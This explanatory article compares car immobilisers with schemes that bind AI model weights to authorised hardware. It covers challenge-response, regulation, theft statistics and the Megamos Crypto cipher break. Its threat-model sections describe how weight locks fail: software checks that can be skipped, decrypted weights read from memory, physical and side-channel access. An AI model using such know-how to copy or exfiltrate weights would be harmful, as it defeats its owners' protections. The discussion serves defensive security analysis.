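# Binding AI model weights to authorised hardware, with the car immobiliser as a model

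## How an immobiliser works and what it would mean to bind a model to hardware

An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a vehicle's engine from running until it recognises an authorised key. Turning the lock or joining the wires behind it is not enough to start the car, because a small chip in the key, called a transponder, must also respond correctly to a cryptographic challenge. Europe, Australia, Canada and other places require immobilisers in new cars.

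Researchers and companies have since proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can normally run the model. Hardware binding covers arrangements meant to make the weights work only on machines their owner has approved, or only with a credential the owner has issued. A stolen copy would then be like a car stolen without its key, though how alike they are depends on the details of both designs.

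### One engine start

*Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015), a study of one widely used transponder, describes an immobiliser as having three parts. The transponder is in the plastic of the key, and an antenna coil is in the dashboard, usually around the ignition lock. The third part, the immobiliser unit, connects directly to the engine control unit (ECU), the on-board computer that controls fuel and ignition.

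The transponder has no battery. When the driver switches on the ignition, the coil produces a weak magnetic field, which induces enough current in the key to wake the chip, and the chip sends back its identity number. (The battery in a car key powers the remote control for the doors, which works at a much higher frequency and only when someone presses a button.) The immobiliser unit then transmits a random number, called the challenge. The chip combines the challenge with a secret number in its memory and returns the result. The car's electronics hold the same secret, so the immobiliser unit can do the same calculation and compare the results. Unless the two results match, the ECU blocks fuel injection and disables the spark plugs and ignition circuit.

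Engineers call this exchange challenge-response. The car and transponder send only the challenge and the reply by radio, never the secret. The digital signature transponder from Texas Instruments, which many Ford and Toyota cars have used, takes a 40-bit challenge and returns a 24-bit reply. In Megamos Crypto, the product that Verdult and colleagues studied, the car has to authenticate first. It sends a random number and a value that only a holder of the secret could have computed, and the transponder replies only if that value is right. If the exchange fails, the car retries about 20 times before showing a warning on the dashboard.

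A simplified example shows why the car sends a random challenge. Suppose the car and the key share the secret number 37, and the key answers each challenge by multiplying it by 37 and keeping the last two digits. On Monday the car sends 13. The key computes 13 × 37 = 481 and replies 81. The car does the same calculation, gets 81, and starts. A thief with a radio receiver has recorded both the 13 and the 81.

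On Tuesday the thief gets into the car with a device that plays back 81. But the car has drawn a new challenge, 58, and 58 × 37 = 2146, so the right reply is now 46 and the recording fails. Under this rule 81 is the correct reply only to 13, so if challenges run from 0 to 99, the old recording has one chance in a hundred of working. A real 24-digit binary reply has about 16.8 million possible values, so an old reply will fit a new challenge roughly once in that many attempts.

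Early immobilisers did not send the key a challenge. The key sent the same code every time, so a recording of that code would have started the car on any later day.

A thief who knows the rule can still defeat the toy system. Using Monday's two numbers, the thief can try every secret from 0 to 99 and find that only 37 turns 13 into 81. The thief's device can then compute the right reply to any challenge. This is emulation, making one device answer as if it were another. Fresh random challenges defeat recordings but do not prevent emulation. To protect the secret, a real product replaces multiplication with a scrambling rule called a cipher and uses a secret too long for anyone to try every possibility. The challenges must also be unpredictable, because otherwise an attacker could collect the replies from the key in advance.

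### What the car blocks

A correct reply matters only because the car does not run without one, so the strength of an immobiliser also depends on what exactly it disables. The main international rule comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes technical standards for vehicles. Part IV of UNECE's *Regulation No 116* (2012) deals with immobilisers, and its paragraph 8.3.1.1 allows two means of stopping the vehicle and requires at least one of them:

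- For devices fitted after sale, and for vehicles with diesel engines, the immobiliser may disable "at least two separate vehicle circuits" that the vehicle needs to move under its own power. The examples given are the starter motor, the ignition, the fuel supply and a type of air-released brake.
- Otherwise the immobiliser must interfere "by code" with at least one control unit that the vehicle needs in order to operate.

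So the "two circuits" requirement is not universal. A petrol car with a factory-fitted immobiliser can comply through coded interference with a single control unit, and another paragraph expressly lets manufacturers build the immobiliser into the engine management system.

Cutting two circuits makes an immobiliser slower to bypass than cutting one. If only the starter motor is disabled, a thief can start the engine by reconnecting it or by letting the car roll downhill in gear. If the fuel supply is cut as well, the engine will turn but not fire until the thief finds and repairs a second break elsewhere in the vehicle. Each extra cut adds time but doesn't require a different skill, since the work is all rewiring.

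Coded interference is harder to bypass by rewiring because the control unit needs a valid code. A thief who cannot supply one has to consider replacing the unit, so UNECE also requires that replacing a major component to get round the immobiliser be difficult and slow.

The regulation requires an immobiliser that nobody can defeat "rapidly and without attracting attention", for instance with cheap tools that are easy to hide, but the device need not be unbreakable. The requirements for codes follow the same principle. An electronic unlocking device needs at least 50,000 possible codes, together with codes that change after each use, a limit on guessing that makes a full search last ten days, or both. With 50,000 codes, a limit of 5,000 attempts a day would be enough. A thief is unlikely to get ten days inside a parked car, but could get them after towing it to a garage.

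UNECE has since split Regulation 116 into three and moved these requirements to Regulation 162, in force since 30 September 2021. Pakistan's standards authority, PSQCA, reprinted that text in *Uniform Technical Prescriptions Concerning Approval of Immobilizers* (2022), where the requirement on circuits and control units appears in the same words. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists a March 2022 supplement that reworded the paragraph to refer to normal use of the vehicle's power source, another from the same month that added digital keys, and proposals from 2026 for driverless vehicles. Australia accepts Regulations 116 and 162 as equivalent to its own rule, the Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 82/00* (2006), which covers passenger cars built from 1 July 2001.

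### Why a copied model runs anywhere

Model weights have no such protection, because they are just numbers. A very small model might multiply its first input by 0.8 and its second by 0.3, its two weights, and add the results. Training finds good values for the weights and accounts for most of the cost of making a model. A large language model repeats the same sort of arithmetic with far more weights, in some cases more than a trillion. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

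The number 0.8 is not tied to the machine that computed it, so any computer with enough memory and suitable software can do the multiplication. A branch of the industry relies on this to distribute open weights, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines as trained weights released for anyone to download and run. Weights that their owner never meant to release are just as portable. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama models, which leaked even though Meta gave them only to people who had signed its terms.

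How well a stolen model runs still depends on the hardware. The largest models need expensive chips to run at a useful speed. Chips also differ in the number formats they support and in how they round, so the same calculation can give slightly different results on two chips. Software can imitate a feature that a chip lacks, but Clifford and colleagues note that this often uses orders of magnitude more energy per operation. These differences inconvenience a thief but rarely prevent them from using the model, unless someone deliberately designs them to.

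Encryption could make the stored weights useless to anyone without the key. Suppose a weight consists of the digits 427 and the owner has a secret key, 915. Adding the two digit by digit and dropping any carry gives 332, and the owner stores only that result. Anyone with the key can reverse the addition and recover 427. Without the key, every number from 000 to 999 is an equally good guess, and a model built from such guesses produces noise. Real systems use a standard cipher with one short key for the whole file, but the result is the same.

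The key must then reach only authorised hardware, the machines on which the owner intends the weights to run. A manufacturer can place the key in the chip, or a designer can derive it from a measurable property of the chip, known as a hardware fingerprint. Alternatively, the chip can supply a signed statement of what it is and what software it runs (attestation), after which the owner sends the key over a network (key release).

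Clifford and colleagues work mainly with fingerprints. They say their locks function similarly to ordinary encryption but use the hardware's own characteristics as key material, so nobody has to manage keys separately or buy special cryptographic hardware. They offer the locks as a complement to encrypted storage and warn that none of their mechanisms provides security by itself.

### The two designs side by side

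| In the car | In a bound model | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| The key, with its transponder | The authorised chip, or a credential issued to it | The driver takes the key away from the car. The chip stays in the machine that runs the model |
| The secret number that key and car share | The decryption key for the weights | The car's secret only shows that the key is genuine. The decryption key also turns the file back into weights |
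| The ECU | The software, or protected area of a chip, that decrypts and loads the weights | A substitute ECU may run the engine. A substitute loader still needs the decryption key |
| The blocked fuel and ignition circuits | The weights in encrypted form | A blocked circuit works again once someone reconnects it. Encrypted weights have no such connection to restore |
| The engine | The decrypted weights, running on a processor | Nobody can duplicate an engine by copying a file |

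The differences in the middle rows arise because a gate blocks the use of something that would otherwise work, while encryption leaves a thief with nothing that works without the key.

An immobiliser is a gate in front of an engine, fuel pump and spark plugs that all still work. Even if the cipher in the key is perfect, a thief who finds another way to supply the engine with fuel and spark can drive off without breaking it. Getting the protected thing to run without passing the check is called a bypass. The regulation makes a bypass slow but can hardly do more, because a manufacturer cannot encrypt the engine's mechanical parts.

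If the weights are encrypted, removing the check does not give a thief a working model. In the toy example, a thief who deletes the entire checking program still has only the encrypted value, 332.

Much of what people call hardware binding is nevertheless a gate. Clifford and colleagues describe the traditional method, in which a program measures the hardware's fingerprint and compares it with an expected value to decide whether the hardware is genuine. If the weights are stored on the disk in usable form, a thief can load them with a different program that skips the check. The practical test for any proposal is whether the model would still run with the check removed.

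A hard lock is meant to make the model useless on unauthorised hardware. A soft lock only makes the model slower or less accurate there, so a thief can still use it.

Encryption still relies on a person or program to decide which machines receive the decryption key, and an attacker who can fool that person or program gets the weights. The unencrypted weights also exist somewhere in the machine for as long as the model runs, because a processor needs a weight's actual value to multiply by it. An attacker who can read the right part of memory at the right moment therefore doesn't need the key. Methods exist for computing on data that stay encrypted, but Clifford and colleagues judged them in 2024 to be impractical for wide adoption.

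### Three attackers

Whether a lock holds therefore depends on what the attacker starts with. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks that a design is meant to resist and those that it leaves out. Three attackers are enough to compare the designs.

The file thief has only a copy of the weights as stored, which may have come from a server, a backup or an employee's laptop. Clifford and colleagues assume this adversary, who has the model's parameters and architecture, lacks the authorised hardware, and wants to run the model elsewhere with as little loss as possible. Good encryption stops the file thief completely if the key was not stored with the file, but a software gate hardly slows the thief down.

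The software intruder controls the programs on an authorised machine, possibly from another continent, but cannot touch the chips. The intruder may be a criminal who broke in or an administrator at the company that rents out the machine. Checking whether the hardware is genuine achieves little, because it is genuine. Protection depends on whether the intruder's programs can read the memory that holds the unencrypted weights. Chip makers try to prevent this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's operator. An intruder who cannot read the weights may still be able to query the model on that machine, which binding does not prevent.

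The hardware holder is an attacker with physical access to the authorised machine, and the time and instruments to examine it. Clifford and colleagues state explicitly that their locks are not designed to resist such people, nor sophisticated side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's timing or power use. Against stronger adversaries they suggest adding existing protections such as TEEs. This limit is reasonable for a lightweight lock, but it leaves out attackers who can buy, rent or steal an approved machine.

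### Where the comparison strains

A car thief resembles the hardware holder more than the other two, because the immobiliser unit, the ECU and every blocked circuit leave with the car, and the thief can work on them later in private. Someone who copies an encrypted file from a company that keeps its keys elsewhere has only the file and may never come near the lock. The car comparison therefore understates the protection encryption can give against file theft. That advantage disappears when the owner ships the model to customers, as with an app on a phone, because the file, the lock and in some form the key all travel together.

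The more important difference is that a model can be copied, which makes a single theft more damaging. A thief who defeats an immobiliser gets one car and has to start again with the next, but a thief who obtains one decrypted copy of a model can make a million more, all without the lock. The owner may not notice the theft, since the original is still there, and the police cannot recover every copy. Changing the decryption key afterwards protects only copies that are still encrypted.

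A lock on model weights has to meet a much higher standard than a car immobiliser, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose a thousand cars each have a one per cent chance that a thief defeats the immobiliser. On average ten are stolen and 990 owners keep their cars, which most people would call a success and which a law on immobilisers can aim for. Now suppose a thousand machines all hold the same weights, each with an independent one per cent chance of leaking them. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, so the weights almost certainly leak even though each lock is as good as the immobiliser. The example is artificial, since real failures are not independent, but that is little comfort because a flaw in one chip usually affects every chip of its type.

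The owner of model weights needs protection for less time than the owner of a car. A car may be worth stealing for ten years or more, whereas a model soon has rivals that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a rough measure of how soon, using benchmark scores to work out how long ago the best publicly available closed models reached the level of the best open-weight ones. As of 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the same score that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models.

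The lag on the day of release matters more to a thief. Kimi's weights became public 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached that score. By this measure, someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its first day would have been about two months ahead of people who waited for a free download. Raschka found lags of 71 to 175 days for other major open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different measure, the length of task that models can complete, and reaches a similar figure, with open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones.

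A lock that held for six months would have protected most of the lead that these closed models had over open-weight ones. But it would be unwise to design for exactly six months. The lag is counted from a closed model's public release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so weights stolen before release could be worth more for longer. An overall score can also hide a much larger gap in one ability, which may be the one the thief wants. Past lags also don't guarantee the length of the next one. On the day of Raschka's comparison, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 against Kimi's 337, and no open-weight model had yet matched it.

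## What compulsory immobilisers did to car theft

Ordinary thieves have been trying to defeat immobilisers for about forty years, so cars provide the best evidence of how this kind of lock performs outside a laboratory. The European Union required the devices in all new passenger cars from October 1998, Australia from July 2001 and Canada from 2007. The United States has never required them, although many American cars have them. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* cites a review of 16 studies from four countries, and 15 of those studies found that immobilisers reduced theft.

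The size of the reduction is harder to establish because manufacturers began fitting immobilisers before the laws took effect, and cars with immobilisers are newer on average than cars without them. Thieves may also switch to unprotected cars.

### The Dutch natural experiment

The economists van Ours and Vollaard dealt with these problems by studying the Netherlands. *The engine immobiliser* (2016) estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40 per cent, after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. An earlier working paper version, *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), puts the reduction at about 50 per cent and explains the method in detail.

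They treated the EU rule as a natural experiment, a situation in which an outside event decides who receives a treatment. Owners who choose to buy a lock may also be more likely to park in a garage, so a simple comparison could credit the lock with protection that the garage provided. Under the EU rule, a car's year of manufacture decided whether it had the device. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998, much faster than alarms or central locking spread.

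The Dutch vehicle registry supplied records of all car thefts from 1995 to 2008. For 24 common models, van Ours and Vollaard divided the number of thefts by the number of cars on the road, separately for each age of car and each calendar year. Immobilisers became standard in the Volkswagen Golf in 1995 but in the Ford Escort only in 1998, so a Golf and an Escort built in 1996 were the same age and on the same streets, but only the Golf had an immobiliser as standard. Many such differences in timing let the economists separate the effect of immobilisers from the effects of a car's model, age and year of manufacture, and from national trends.

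To measure displacement, the researchers compared thefts of unprotected cars before and after protected cars of the same model came on the market. Thefts of the unprotected cars rose, as would be expected if thieves were switching to these older cars.

Suppose thieves took 100 cars from a given large number before the change. The working paper's estimates imply that they would afterwards take 63 from the same number of protected cars, a reduction of 37 per cent, and about 130 from the same number of unprotected ones. Comparing 63 with 130 would overstate the immobiliser's effect as a halving of theft, because part of that gap comes from thieves moving to the older, unprotected cars.

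The working paper gives this last figure as 46 per cent because it treats a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage. The exact conversion is 37 per cent, close to the 40 per cent in the published article. This estimate applies to a country in which every car has an immobiliser. While some cars still lack one, their owners suffer the extra thefts and the national reduction is smaller. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 17 to 52 per cent, and the evidence for displacement is statistically weak.

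Even so, immobilisers cost much less than the thefts they prevented. In their published article, van Ours and Vollaard calculate that averting one theft takes 34 immobilisers at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros. They cite estimates that a theft costs society 5,000 to 12,000 euros. The figure of 34 follows roughly from the working paper's inputs. Thieves took about 0.5 per cent of Dutch cars a year before the rule, and a car lasted about 14.5 years, so its lifetime chance of being stolen was about 7.25 per cent. Averting 40 per cent of that saves 0.029 thefts per car, or one for about every 34 cars.

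Immobilisers did least for the cars thieves most wanted. Thefts of small, cheap cars fell by about half, and thefts of compact and mid-size cars by a little over a quarter, after the same conversion from logarithms. For executive cars, represented by the Mercedes E-class and BMW 5 series, the estimated fall was 15 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Thieves had previously stolen executive cars at about four times the rate of the cheapest ones.

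Some of that difference may arise because expensive cars were more likely to have immobilisers before the devices became standard. But van Ours and Vollaard also cite police investigators who thought that joyriders and people looking for a lift home gave up more easily than professionals. A professional could steal the key or take the car away on a lorry.

### General Motors and the American decline

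American manufacturers had a different reason to fit immobilisers. A 1984 law required them to mark the parts of frequently stolen models, unless they fitted an anti-theft device that the government judged equally effective. General Motors (GM) introduced an immobiliser called PASS-key in 1986 and extended it to most of its high-theft models by 1994.

*The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compared those models with similar cars that had no such device. The Ford Mustang, for example, was one of the controls for the Pontiac Firebird. The comparison covers 141,385 thefts between 1983 and 1995. The rates below are thefts of new cars per 1,000 produced.

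| | Average, 1983–88 | Average, 1992–95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM models that received PASS-key | 9.53 | 2.09 | −78% |
| Similar models without it | 4.46 | 4.30 | −4% |

The theft rate of the GM models fell from about twice that of the control group to about half. That is a relative drop of 77 per cent, which Farrell rounds to 80.

Most of the fall came within four years, while the control group's theft rate hardly changed, so it is difficult to think of a cause other than PASS-key. The size of its effect is less certain. Farrell notes that thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose as GM and Ford protected their riskiest models. If some thieves switched to cars in the control group, the comparison overstates PASS-key's effect, because fewer of those cars would have been stolen without it.

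Farrell goes much further and concludes that immobilisers caused the whole 80 per cent decline in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. The GM comparison cannot establish that by itself, because it stops in 1995 and counts only cars stolen in the year they were made. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that only about a third of cars on American roads had an immobiliser around 2010. If immobilisers prevented 80 per cent of thefts of the cars that had them, and thieves had previously stolen all cars equally often, fitting them to a third of cars would cut total thefts by about 27 per cent.

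Farrell answers that manufacturers protected the riskiest cars first. This is a good but partial answer, since GM cars made up 54 per cent of new-car thefts in 1985, and the share of protected cars kept rising after 2010. But immobilisers could explain the whole fall in thefts only if protected cars would otherwise have accounted for nearly all thefts.

Other researchers have attributed about half of the declines in car theft in Britain and Australia to immobilisers. Farrell argues that they overlooked devices fitted before the laws took effect, and that the Dutch estimate is too low partly because it leaves out sports and luxury cars. He assumes an 80 per cent reduction in theft for those cars, which is doubtful because the reduction in the Dutch data was smallest for the most expensive cars.

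Many other crimes also fell in the United States over these decades. Farrell suggests that immobilisers may have contributed to this, because stealing a car is often a young offender's first crime. The same pattern would appear if something else had reduced crime in general, and the GM data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The data are good evidence that immobilisers sharply reduced thefts of the cars that had them, but much weaker evidence that no other factor contributed.

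PASS-key was also a simple lock that checked a stored code without sending a fresh challenge. It still kept most thieves away from Firebirds and Camaros, so a large fall in theft does not show that a lock's cryptography is strong.

Thieves did learn to get around security devices, and Farrell describes the decades since as an arms race. Ignition locks, which American cars had from 1969, reduced theft by about a third in the 1970s, but the effect faded once thieves found ways to break them. GM replaced PASS-key with a second version after weaknesses came to light, then with a system called Passlock, which was meant to be tamper-proof but wasn't. Transponder keys followed. British insurers' standards went through six generations of immobiliser between 1993 and 2014.

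Farrell thinks this contest between manufacturers and thieves helps explain why national car theft fell slowly, by an average of 6.1 per cent a year from 1991 to 2019, and rose in some years. Manufacturers could tolerate thieves defeating some locks because the next year's cars would have better ones. The owner of an AI model cannot tolerate a single failure, because a thief needs only one decrypted copy.

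### What the stolen cars had fitted in Australia

Australian records also show how different designs of immobiliser performed. In *Engine Immobilisers*, Potter and Thomas (2001) matched police reports from the year 2000 with registrations in every state except Western Australia. Of 116,906 stolen vehicles, 91.2 per cent had no factory-fitted immobiliser, 4.9 per cent had one that fell short of the Australian standard, and 3.9 per cent had one that met it. The table gives thefts per 10,000 registered vehicles.

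| Factory-fitted immobiliser | All vehicles | Built after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140.1 | 47.8 |
| Below the Australian standard | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Meets the Australian standard | 29.1 | 29.0 |

In the first column, an approved immobiliser appears to reduce theft by 79 per cent. Among vehicles built after 1991, the difference shrinks to 39 per cent, because much of the apparent benefit came from comparing new cars with old ones. The second comparison is still rough because the cars differ in model and price.

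Devices below the standard gave no visible protection. Many had a timed override, which switched the immobiliser off some time after a failed attempt to start the car. One common design combined an encrypted code with such an override, and thieves stole 63.0 per 10,000 of those cars, compared with 23.4 per 10,000 for cars with encrypted transponders and no override. The override was especially common in Holdens, which thieves may have preferred for other reasons, but encryption could not have helped much in an immobiliser that eventually switched itself off.

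Western Australia began subsidising immobilisers for existing cars in 1997, and from 1999 required them when a used car changed hands. The Australian Institute of Criminology gives theft rates of 73.8 per 10,000 for cars fitted under the voluntary scheme and 109.9 for cars without an immobiliser. Cars in both groups averaged about 15 years old. Owners who volunteered may have been more careful in other ways, so the one-third difference is probably an upper estimate of the immobilisers' effect.

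Vehicle thefts in Australia fell from 127,141 in 2000 to 64,050 in 2006, according to *Car thieves immobilised*, an article in the Australian insurance trade press about a report for the National Motor Vehicle Theft Reduction Council. By 2006, 23 per cent of stolen vehicles had an approved immobiliser, up from 3.9 per cent in 2000, and about 70 per cent had none.

Far more cars now had an immobiliser, so the higher share among stolen cars does not show that thieves had beaten the device. If every car had one, so would every stolen car, however well it worked. The theft rate is a better guide. Among vehicles less than ten years old, the Australian Institute of Criminology gives a rate of 20.5 per 10,000 with an approved device and 32.5 with none. The rate with a device was thus 37 per cent lower, almost the same difference as in 2000.

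Immobilisers probably don't explain the whole halving of Australian car theft. The institute describes a study by Kriven and Ziersch, who found an unexpectedly large fall in thefts of cars that were 10 to 13 years old in 2004, and so were built well before the national requirement. They suggested that some of those models might have had early immobilisers, or that new rules on reusing the identification numbers of written-off cars had made stolen cars harder to disguise.

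### Hyundai and Kia cars sold without immobilisers

American law did not require immobilisers, so Hyundai and Kia kept selling many models in the United States without them after most rivals had adopted them. Thefts of these cars rose sharply in the early 2020s. Thieves only had to learn which models lacked immobilisers, and Consumer Reports' *How to Keep Your Car From Getting Stolen* says social media trends helped to drive the thefts.

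Hyundais and Kias made up 21 per cent of American vehicle thefts in 2023, 16 per cent in 2024 and 14 per cent in 2025, according to figures from the National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB), an insurers' organisation, reported in Insurance Journal's *Vehicle Thefts Declined Nearly 25% Last Year* (2026). Total thefts fell from a record 1,020,729 in 2023 (News 12's *AAA*, 2026) to 659,880 in 2025. These figures imply that thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell by 57 per cent, from about 214,000 in 2023 to 92,000 in 2025, while thefts of all other makes fell by about 30 per cent.

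The companies had responded with software updates and other anti-theft measures. The faster fall for their cars suggests that the measures helped, but the national figures cannot show how much, because police and insurers were also trying to reduce theft and the social media trend may have faded.

The Hyundai Elantra was still the most stolen model in 2025, with 21,732 thefts, and in July 2026 the Colorado State Patrol warned owners about rising Kia and Hyundai thefts in the south-west of the state, as Blyn (2026) reported in *New data shows increased Kia, Hyundai thefts in southwestern Colorado*. Nationally, vehicle thefts continued to fall, and were 21 per cent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Insurance Crime Bureau's *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Fall 21% in First Half of 2026* (2026). That decrease implies about 264,000 thefts in the half-year. Rufiange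 (2026), in *Les vols de véhicules sont en baisse dans tous les États américains*, notes that thefts fell in every state.

Making immobilisers compulsory did not end car theft in Canada either. The rule had been in force for about 16 years when thieves took 33,338 passenger vehicles in the first half of 2023. The figure for the first half of 2026 was 20,759, according to Insurance Portal's *Vehicle thefts down 10 per cent in first half of 2026* (2026). Équité Association, the insurance body that compiled the numbers, says further progress depends on modernising vehicle security standards, according to Auto Service World's *Auto theft drop 10 per cent in first half of 2026* (2026). Some thieves now use electronic methods that avoid the key check.

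### Thieves who want one particular car

Joyriders usually abandon a stolen car, while professionals sell it or break it up for parts, so recovery rates give a rough clue to who is stealing cars. Potter and Thomas found that police recovered 82 per cent of stolen cars without an immobiliser but 65 per cent of those with an approved one. They concluded that joyriders were probably less able to steal the protected cars, leaving professionals with a larger share of the thefts.

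Potter and Thomas's most extreme example is a version of the BMW M3 with an encrypted transponder. In 2000, thieves took 19 of the roughly 700 registered, a rate of 269.5 per 10,000, which was more than eleven times the average for cars with the same class of lock. Sixteen of the thefts were in New South Wales, and the owners got back fewer than half of the 19 cars. The numbers are small, but they thought professionals had targeted the model.

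Thieves who want a particular car may not show up in an average theft rate. Suppose that 90 of 100 thieves will take any convenient car and the other ten have an order for a particular one. A lock that stops all 90 but none of the ten reduces theft by 90 per cent, yet gives no protection to an owner whose car has been ordered. Someone trying to steal the weights of a leading AI model is more like one of the ten, because the nearest free substitute may be months behind.

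Theft counts also don't show how a car was stolen. An immobiliser can only prevent thefts in which someone starts the engine without the proper key, so the counts include cars taken with a stolen key or a tow truck, even if the lock worked perfectly. A low theft rate may mean that the lock is strong or that few thieves have learned how to attack it. To find out which, someone has to attack the lock itself, as Verdult and colleagues did with the Megamos Crypto transponder.

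## Megamos Crypto: copying the key by breaking its cipher

Megamos Crypto is a transponder that the Swiss company EM Microelectronic developed for car keys. It has a 96-bit secret key and a cipher whose design the manufacturer kept confidential. In 2012 Verdult, Garcia and Ege worked out the cipher's design and found three ways to recover the secret key by radio. They then started several cars with a device that imitated the transponder.

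Police had told Verdult and colleagues that thieves sometimes took cars by methods nobody could explain. Other researchers had already broken three of the four widely used immobiliser transponders, all except Megamos Crypto. EM claimed to have sold more than 100 million immobiliser chips, including other models. Verdult and colleagues listed cars from 26 makes that had used Megamos Crypto in at least some years, from the Fiat Punto to the Ferrari California.

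### How the cipher became known

According to Communications of the ACM (2013), the French company Thales created the Megamos Crypto cipher in the mid-1990s and licensed it to EM, which built it into a chip. EM sold the chip to Delphi, a parts supplier, and Delphi sold complete immobilisers to Volkswagen and other carmakers.

Another company, which made equipment for locksmiths to program replacement keys, had included the whole cipher in its product's software. Verdult and colleagues extracted the cipher by analysing that software, although its elaborate defences against analysis made the job difficult.

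The key-programming product cost €1,000. Reading the cipher from the chip's circuits would have cost about €50,000, according to evidence in a later court case. Both figures appear in a critique of that case by the lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2013). Even the higher sum was roughly the price of one expensive car, and every car with the chip used the same cipher. The software had been online since 2009 (Bitdefender, 2015).

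Cryptographers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that an attacker knows the cipher, so that security depends only on the key. An owner can replace a key that an attacker has learned more easily than anyone can replace a cipher in millions of chips already sold.

Secrecy may have delayed the attack, since the cipher was about 15 years old when the researchers broke it. But secrecy also kept the design from people who might have found its faults before carmakers fitted the chip to so many cars. Verdult (2015) argues in *The (in)security of proprietary cryptography* that buyers of a secret cipher depend entirely on the chip company's competence, because outsiders can hardly assess the cipher. Verdult and colleagues say that the first attack often follows within weeks once outsiders learn such a design.

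### Why a 96-bit key did not help

A 96-bit key has 2⁹⁶ possible values, far too many to try. But key length sets only an upper limit on an attacker's work, and three weaknesses in Megamos Crypto reduced that work.

One weakness was in the cipher itself. The chip calculates its reply in a working memory called the internal state. In Megamos Crypto this state is only 56 bits, so it has at most 2⁵⁶ possible values, however long the key is.

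Suppose a simplified chip has a six-digit secret key, but mixes it with the car's challenge into a two-digit number and computes its reply from that number alone. A thief who has recorded a reply can try the 100 two-digit numbers instead of a million keys. In the real cipher, the internal state plays the role of the two-digit number. An attacker can also work backwards from that state towards the secret key, and use a second recorded exchange between the car and the chip to rule out wrong candidates.

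Using a simulated chip design, Verdult and colleagues estimated that a specialised machine with 120 programmable chips could search all the states in less than two days, but they did not report a full search. At the estimated speed, trying every 96-bit key would take about six billion years. A 12-terabyte table of precomputed results would reduce the work to 2⁴⁹ lookups, though they thought this would be difficult with ordinary consumer hardware.

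The other two weaknesses came from the way the car industry set up the chips. Many keys in use had memory that anyone could overwrite by radio, because it was unlocked or had a publicly known default PIN. An attacker could not read the secret from this memory. But the chip stored the secret in six blocks and let each one be overwritten separately, so an attacker could test guesses about part of the secret without knowing the rest.

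The writable memory let an attacker find the secret key one part at a time, which reduced the search to about 197,000 attempts. Similarly, a padlock with six wheels has a million combinations, but a thief needs at most 60 tries if each wheel clicks at the right digit. The attack took 30 minutes, nearly all of it spent communicating with the car key, and the remaining calculation took less than a second on a laptop.

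Many of the secrets the researchers recovered began with 32 zeros. Some carmakers had apparently used only 64 of the 96 bits, probably for compatibility with older immobilisers. Verdult and colleagues calculated that a laptop with a 1.5-terabyte table could find such a secret within a few minutes from two recorded exchanges, even if the carmaker had locked the memory. The specialised machine would take less than five days to prepare the table, which would work for every secret with those zeros. One secret, from a German car, had such a regular pattern that they estimated its effective length at 24 bits, or about 16.8 million possibilities.

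### What the copied key could do

The writable-memory attack is the only one Verdult and colleagues report using on real cars. They recovered the secrets of several cars of different makes and models, then started the engines with an emulator that could answer any challenge because it held the right secret.

A thief would still have to defeat the mechanical ignition lock in cars that had one. In cars with a start button, the immobiliser was often the only protection against someone driving them away. In *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, Verdult and Garcia (2015) criticise manufacturers for removing the mechanical key without strengthening the cryptography.

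All three attacks need radio contact at close range with both the car and its key. The researchers suggested that an attacker might have both for a while during valet parking or car rental. A thief who finds a locked car on the street cannot use these methods without also getting close to its key.

Press reports tended to combine the easiest parts of the different attacks. The Independent's *Car hacking scandal* reported that listening to two exchanges was enough to copy a key easily. However, unless the key is predictable, the attacker also needs up to two days on a specialised machine. Connett's *Car-hacking scandal* (2015) reported that four in ten car thefts in London involved electronic hacking. That figure covers every electronic method, so it is not evidence that thieves were copying Megamos Crypto keys.

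### The injunction

The researchers told EM about the weaknesses in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013 at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. In this practice, called responsible disclosure, the finder tells the manufacturer privately and sets a publication date, usually about six weeks later for software and six months later for hardware. The researchers allowed nine months, but EM responded slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013.

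Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to stop publication. It could sue there because Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham. According to IOL, Volkswagen argued that publishing the cipher would be "highly damaging" and would "facilitate theft of cars". The researchers answered that the danger was overblown, that a ban would interfere with legitimate academic work, and that car owners needed to know how secure their cars were.

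The legal claim was breach of confidence. An earlier English case had allowed people to take apart a product they had bought to learn its secrets, so it mattered how the maker of the key-programming software had obtained the cipher. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that Mr Justice Birss found enough doubt about the software's legitimacy to treat this case differently. On 25 June he granted an injunction pending a full trial. He acknowledged the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

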